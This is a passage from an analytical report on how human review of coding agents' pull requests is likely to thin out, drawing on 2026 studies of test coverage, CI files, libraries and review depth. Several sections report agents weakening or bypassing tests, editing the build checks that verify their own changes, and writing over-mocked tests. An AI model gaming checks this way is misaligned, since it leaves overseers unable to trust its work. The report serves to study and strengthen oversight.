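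Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as claims to test. Its sources record the beliefs of practitioners, many of whom are early adopters or software vendors, and language models may have written some of the documents. The claim that the team decides is also slightly overstated, because an open-source maintainer can limit incoming pull requests but can't control how many people use agents to write them, and few teams can influence how good the available AI reviewers are.

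The loops nevertheless expose a gap in the inspection rule, which treats the human's catch rate as fixed. Suppose a team's tests catch 70 percent of faults, and the team correctly skips reading changes. Its reviewers then lose practice, and their catch rate falls from 50 to 30 percent. If the tests later get worse and catch only 40 percent, reading would save 36 dollars, so under the rule, the team would still skip it. Reviewers who had stayed in practice would have saved 60 dollars, enough to justify reading.

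Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take manual control briefly each shift to keep up their skills. A reviewer could likewise read some of the changes she would skip under the rule. In the example, each extra review would cost the team 10 dollars more than it saved while the tests were good.

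## Where is oversight of coding agents likely to thin out?

People who have too little time to review all of an agent's work stop checking some kinds of change before others, and they can keep approving changes long after they stop reading them. The history of earlier tools and the first data on agents support seven forecasts about where human attention will thin out by the end of 2028 in teams that take no special measures to prevent it. The percentages are rough judgements of how likely each forecast is to hold.

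| Forecast | Confidence | Sign that it is happening | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine changes with passing checks lose human readers first | 85% | Unreviewed merges are mostly small fixes, tests and clean-ups | Teams skip login code or database changes just as often |
| 2. Review depth falls before review coverage | 75% | Comments per changed line fall while the share of approved changes holds steady | Coverage falls first, or quieter reviewers catch as many planted faults |
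| 3. Review by the invoker alone replaces independent review | 70% | Fewer agent-written changes have a second person's approval | Agents' changes get a second reviewer as often as people's |
| 4. Tests and build files get less scrutiny than the code they check | 85% | In mixed pull requests, reviewers comment mainly on the program's code | Tests and build files draw as many comments per file |
| 5. Libraries that agents add go unread | 90% | New libraries enter without any human comment about them | Reviewers regularly question or replace the agent's choice |
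| 6. Faults in design, maintainability and shared understanding go unnoticed longest | 65% | Developers trace problems to agent-written changes that are many months old | Old agent-written code needs no more repair than people's code of the same age |
| 7. Reviewers relax most after a long run of clean changes | 60% | Reviewers miss more planted faults as the run gets longer | They catch the same share however long the run |

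### Routine changes with a green tick

Teams that used dependency bots wrote rules to auto-merge updates with passing builds. By the inspection rule, this makes sense when a change is unlikely to contain a fault that the tests would miss. Review of agents' changes already follows the same pattern. In projects that merged some of these changes unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found that people skipped reviewing tests and refactorings more often than bug fixes. Overall review coverage had recovered by early 2026, so this forecast is about which changes people will stop reviewing first and doesn't assume a general collapse of review.

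The danger depends on whether a passing build has tested the changed code. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran the tests of 44 projects on agents' merged pull requests, leaving out any test changes the agents had made. In 64.8 percent of the 1,664 Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines. For these changes, a passing build showed at most that the agent hadn't broken something else. Coverage was higher in Java projects, where the tests ran 71 percent of the changed lines in the median pull request.

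In both languages, more than 80 percent of the new lines in error-handling blocks were untested, even counting the agents' own tests. These lines run only when something goes wrong, so a fault in them can stay hidden for a long time. If nobody reads the change either, a user will probably be the first to find the fault.

### Fewer comments before fewer approvals

Comments also fell when teams adopted their first CI service. A project can require an approval before each merge, but it can't easily require the approver to read the code. A reviewer who is short of time can therefore read less, and the log will still show a reviewed change.

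In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues examined, review coverage held at about 80 percent while comments per changed line fell by more than half. At the company that He and colleagues studied, both coverage and commenting fell, but commenting fell more. The share of pull requests with a written human comment dropped by about 46 percent, and the share with any human review dropped by about 24 percent. Agents' changes also get less discussion for their size. Agarwal and colleagues found more than 20 comments per thousand changed lines on 34.5 percent of people's pull requests and 27.8 percent of agents'.

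Other results are less clear. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of pull requests from agents than from people. But the median pull request in both groups had no comments on particular lines, so the number of such comments has little room to fall. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from Copilot and Cursor involved more contributors on average than those from people, possibly because developers revised the code several times during review. Extra revisions can result from either closer review or a worse first draft.

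The 75 percent figure applies to comments. It is less certain that reviewers will also miss more faults, because better agents would give them less to comment on.

### The missing second person

In many small JavaScript libraries, maintainers check outsiders' contributions but not each other's. With agents, more developers work this way. The developer who invokes an agent already knows the task and wants it finished, while a colleague has to learn the background and has other changes to review. By the stricter definition, agents' changes already get independent review about half as often as people's.

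Other people reviewed agent-written changes less often even when the contributor had no formal role in the project, so the gap isn't only due to trusted maintainers using agents to speed up their own work. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) found that, in merged pull requests from June and July 2025, other people reviewed 82.7 percent of these contributors' human-written changes and 63.6 percent of their agent-written ones. The gap remained after adjusting for the size of the change and the project's popularity. But outsiders may have given agents simpler tasks, which need less review.

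Even 63.6 percent may overstate independent review. The researchers excluded comments from the account that opened the pull request, but some agents open pull requests from their own accounts. In those cases, comments from the person who invoked the agent may have counted as independent review.

This prediction is less certain because much of the shift has already happened and a company can stop it with a simple rule that a second person must approve changes. Such a rule works only if the log records who invoked the agent. Otherwise, someone could approve a change that they had the agent submit under its own account, and the log would show two parties.

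### Tests that arrive with the code

Even before agents wrote tests, reviewers paid less attention to them than to program code. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests with at least one reviewer comment in six large projects. When a pull request changed both program and test files, reviewers commented on 35.9 percent of the program files and 26.7 percent of the test files. When it changed only one kind, the figures were almost equal, at 39.3 and 38.1 percent. Reviewers therefore seem willing to discuss tests but give priority to program code when the two arrive together. An earlier study by Spadini and colleagues, which the paper set out to repeat, found that test files were no less prone to defects than program files.

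Automation may have made this worse in some places. After GitHub Actions arrived, reviewers commented less on tests in Pandas and Spark, two widely used data-processing projects. Across all six projects, reviewers' comments did not shift significantly towards the program's code. A significant shift appeared only when the researchers excluded the editor VS Code, where reviewers hardly ever comment on tests, so the paper's description of a "sharp pivot" is too strong.

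Agents give reviewers more tests to read. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Within the same project and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed tests were 1.65 times as high if an agent had taken part. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that tests became more common in agents' pull requests over time.

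Most of the evidence is reassuring about the risk that an agent will weaken an old test to make its own code pass. In the Java projects, pull requests with agent involvement had 24 to 30 percent lower odds of modifying existing tests than people's, and 23 to 49 percent lower odds of deleting them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents carried out 504 programming steps. None of them added a marker to skip a test, and no agent's version passed its tests while failing the original ones.

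Yet Luo and colleagues found 71 failed library upgrades in which an agent had weakened or bypassed tests. Those upgrades were hard and often changed how the program should behave, so the agents had more reason to edit the old tests. Tampering may therefore be rare in ordinary work and more common when an agent has trouble with a task.

New tests that check very little are a more common problem. Dipongkor and colleagues measured pull requests in which agents included test changes. Those changes increased the share of the agent's new lines that ran during testing in only 35.9 percent of the Java pull requests and 22.5 percent of the Python ones. Some of the rest had no room to improve because existing tests already ran every changed line, but this was true of only 8 percent of the Python pull requests without an increase. Three-quarters of those Python pull requests added new tests that ran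 other code. People's tests may be no better, since in the 95 projects that Milanese and colleagues could build, tests covered changes to the program equally well whether or not an agent had taken part.

A test can also run the right lines and still prove little if it uses a mock, which replaces a real component and returns prepared answers. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that, within the same projects, 36 percent of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 28 percent of other test commits. In the calendar program, a mock of the time-zone library could return whatever hour the agent expected for Santiago, so the test would pass even if the real library gave a different answer. To notice this, a reviewer would have to open the test and know how the real library behaves.

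### Build files and instructions to agents

Agents rarely change CI settings. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) found that such changes made up 3.25 percent of the file changes in 8,031 pull requests. Builds succeeded about as often after them (75.6 percent) as after other changes (74.9 percent), and Ghaleb concluded that agents' configuration changes were as reliable as their ordinary code. But a successful build is weak evidence that a change to the build's own configuration was sound, because removing a check also makes success more likely.

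People don't consistently make up for this weakness by reading such changes more closely. *AI builds, We Analyze* (Ghammam and Almukhtar, 2026) examined 387 agent-written pull requests that changed build files, which specify how to compile a program and which libraries it needs. Projects merged 61.4 percent of them, mostly right after the automated checks had passed and without human edits. Reviewers often wrote only "LGTM", short for "looks good to me".

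A scanner found that agents had introduced 364 weaknesses in 66 of the 945 build files. The most common, with 97 cases, was a wildcard in place of a library's version number. A wildcard can let the build fetch a new release without a pull request, so a malicious version could enter the project without review. Most of the files were clean, and agents also removed 54 existing weaknesses.

Soualhi and Suleiman found that people's pull requests had nearly the same review rate whether they changed only the program (72 percent) or also changed deployment files such as CI settings (73 percent). For agents' pull requests, their two datasets gave opposite results. Adding deployment files raised the review rate from 47.5 to 53.1 percent in the larger dataset, which had 687 matched pairs, but lowered it from 52.5 to 36.2 percent in the smaller one, which had 80. The larger sample is better evidence,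 and it suggests that some reviewers notice these files.

Even so, between 43 and 56 percent of the agents' mixed changes merged without any comment or review from another person, compared with 19 percent of people's. Half of these merges took no more than about 31 minutes. Soualhi and Suleiman call the risk "circular verification", because the agent has changed both the program and the process that is supposed to check it.

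Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, are harder still to check. They tell agents how to work in a project, such as which commands to run and which files to leave alone. A wrong instruction can affect every later change, but no test can show whether an instruction is necessary or out of date. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied 2,870 pull requests that changed such files. Of these, 69 percent also changed other files. Only 27.6 percent of the pull requests drew a comment that raised a real concern about the instructions, and in 33 percent the reviewers discussed only other parts of the change. Scrutiny is probably lower overall, because the sample included only pull requests with at least one comment from somebody other than the author.

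AI reviewers didn't fill the gap when Yang and colleagues tested them. Three AI reviewers, each given the full projects, repeated only 1.3 to 3.9 percent of the concerns that the original reviewers had raised. This is a strict test, since two people reading the same file might also criticise different things. But the AI reviewers were especially weak at judging whether a rule should exist at all, the question that most needs someone who knows the project.

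### Libraries that nobody opens

People already merge library updates without reading the code, and a new library brings in far more code than an update does. It may add only one line to the pull request but thousands to the program, and passing tests don't show whether the project needed the library.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes to projects' lists of libraries. When agents added or updated a library, they chose a version with an already published security hole 2.46 percent of the time, compared with 1.64 percent for people. In 87 percent of the cases where agents chose such a version, a safe one was available. The gap between agents and people is only about eight cases in a thousand, but the agents' mistakes were harder to fix. Thirty-seven percent of them required upgrading to a new major version, the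 kind of upgrade most likely to break a program, compared with 13 percent of people's mistakes.

Overall, agents introduced vulnerable versions 98 more times than they fixed them, while people fixed them 1,316 more times than they introduced them. This comparison overstates how well people usually do if a few of them made very large clean-ups. People's pull requests averaged nearly ten library changes each, while agents' averaged fewer than two.

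It is unclear how often agents add libraries. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found 2,128 additions, mostly testing and development tools, in only 1.3 percent of 26,760 pull requests. Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000 additions in a sample from the same collection that was only about a quarter larger. The two teams evidently counted different things, so 1.3 percent may be much too low.

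Software can do part of the checking. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that stops agents from choosing outdated package versions and accepts only the latest one. That would avoid many known security holes, but a rule that always chose the newest release, with no waiting period, could have selected the malicious version of axios during the three-hour attack. Someone still has to weigh old faults against new attacks when setting the rule.

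The 90 percent confidence applies to reading the library's code. Reviewers are more likely to question the choice of library, since they only have to see its name. Projects merged 57.4 percent of the pull requests that added libraries, compared with 72.5 percent of all pull requests in the sample, which may mean that maintainers are wary of new libraries. But merge rates also vary by programming language, so the gap could have other causes.

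### Faults that take months to appear

Reviewers seldom discussed architecture even before agents arrived, and studies of CI mostly measured bugs. A reviewer who approves code that crashes may hear about it the next day and learn from it. If she approves a third way of storing times in the same codebase, the inconsistency may cause trouble a year later for somebody who doesn't know she approved it. Such problems matter because maintenance accounts for around 70 percent of the total cost of software, according to an analysis by Boehm that Rahman and colleagues cite in their study of how long agents' code survives.

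*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed code in 182 projects after it was merged. Agents' code didn't consistently need more maintenance overall, but it needed more bug fixes and introduced more security weaknesses than people's. The maintenance burden of agents' code was larger in projects that merged more code without review. Those projects may also have worse tests or give agents less guidance, so the larger burden can't all be attributed to missing review.

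Experiments avoid some of these problems. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested four models on follow-up tasks in code that either an agent or a person had changed. Success rates were more often lower when the models built on the agent's code. Standard measures of code quality didn't explain this well. The clearest sign in the code was a subtle difference in behavior, which a reviewer could easily miss when the code looks tidy.

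Agents may also inherit tests that already fail. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) separates this problem from awkward code to find out whether any added difficulty in later maintenance comes from the code itself or from the failing tests.

Confidence is only 65 percent, partly because findings on how long agents' code lasts differ depending on how researchers measure it. Reviewers also raise some long-term concerns. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 inline comments on agents' pull requests, which frequently concerned documentation, refactoring and style. A missed design fault will also do less harm if future agents can easily reorganise old code.

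Shared understanding of the code leaves the fewest traces in a repository. A team could test for it by picking a random change merged a month earlier and asking someone other than the person who ran the agent to explain how it works.

### What a long clean run proves

People in the flight simulation noticed fewer failures when the automatic system's reliability stayed constant. A long series of good changes from an agent could have the same effect on reviewers. The testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and the repeat reviewers approved more of agents' work. Both results fit this forecast, but both could have other explanations.

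A clean run is also evidence that an agent is reliable. If 50 similar changes contain no serious faults, a reviewer can be about 95 percent confident that the agent's fault rate is below 6 percent. But she knows only that she found none, and if she notices just half of the faults, the same run is compatible with a rate of nearly 12 percent. If she then reads less closely, she will notice even fewer, so the apparently clean run will grow longer and seem to justify her confidence. The run is also weak evidence of how the agent will perform after a model update or on a different kind of task.

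This forecast is the least certain because nobody has measured whether experienced reviewers miss more faults in agents' pull requests. A team could plant harmless faults after runs of different lengths and compare how many its reviewers catch, though reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully.

### Where attention may grow instead

Security is the best-documented candidate for thinner oversight. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents in the AIDev collection.

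| Agents' closed pull requests | Security-related | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Share merged | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| Median time until closed | 3.9 hours | About 7 minutes |
| Average number of comments | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Much of this gap comes from differences in the pull requests themselves. Codex wrote most of the pull requests unrelated to security, and its pull requests usually closed within minutes whether or not they concerned security. The gap also varied with description length. Among pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions, security-related and other changes merged at similar rates, and both closed within minutes. Security-related changes merged less often (53.4 percent compared with 60.2) and took longer to close (a median of 16.5 hours compared with 5.7) only among pull requests with long descriptions.

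Reviewers therefore seem to give extra attention to large security changes but not to small ones. Changes to security settings closed after a median of 52 minutes, compared with about ten hours for new security features, although one wrong line in a settings file can expose a whole system. In the same projects, maintainers merged 79.2 percent of people's security-related pull requests, a higher share than for agents. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the difference to closer scrutiny of agents' work, but worse or larger changes from agents could also explain it.

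Incidents may bring attention back for a while. More projects adopted cooldowns around the time of the axios attack, and participants in the Python experiment seemed briefly more alert after a visible failure. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice were, if anything, less careful about approving agents' actions. Incidents may therefore change a team's settings more than they change its members' habits.

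Attention may also grow where a project requires evidence, such as the program's output for a summer meeting in Santiago, because the maintainer then has something specific to check. She could then find more faults in the same time, though researchers haven't yet tested this.

### One pull request, step by step

Suppose an agent fixes the calendar's summer-time bug in fifteen lines, adds a time-zone library and edits two tests. One test now expects a different hour, and the other uses a mock instead of the real library. A team with no special rules would probably divide its attention like this.

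| Step | Who would probably look | What could get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the bug and agreeing on a plan | The invoker, fairly closely | A request that mentions only European summer time |
| Installing the library and running commands | Nobody, or the invoker with a quick click | An installation script that copies access keys |
| Running the build | Nobody, unless it fails | The missing Chilean case |
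| Reading an AI reviewer's comments | The invoker, selectively | A useful warning among several unnecessary ones |
| Reading the fifteen lines | The invoker, and a colleague in about one case in four | A poor design that works for now |
| Reading the two tests | The invoker, briefly if at all | A mock that returns the wrong hour |
| Checking the library | The invoker, who sees only its name and version | A known security hole or an unnecessary library |
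| Merging | The invoker or a maintainer | Anything the earlier steps missed |
| Using the calendar in Santiago | A user, and then whoever has to repair it | – |

A maintainer might still reject the fix. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that projects merged 65 percent of agents' bug fixes, with rates from 42 percent for Copilot to 82 percent for Codex. But merge rates don't show which files anyone read before deciding whether to merge.

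The team could change several rows of the table without reading every line. It could put the two tests in a separate pull request, so reviewers wouldn't have to split their attention between the tests and the fix, and require a second person to approve any new library by name. It could also ask the invoker to run the program with the real library for one date in Berlin and one in Santiago. This check would take a few minutes and expose the bug even if the agent's tests had missed it.
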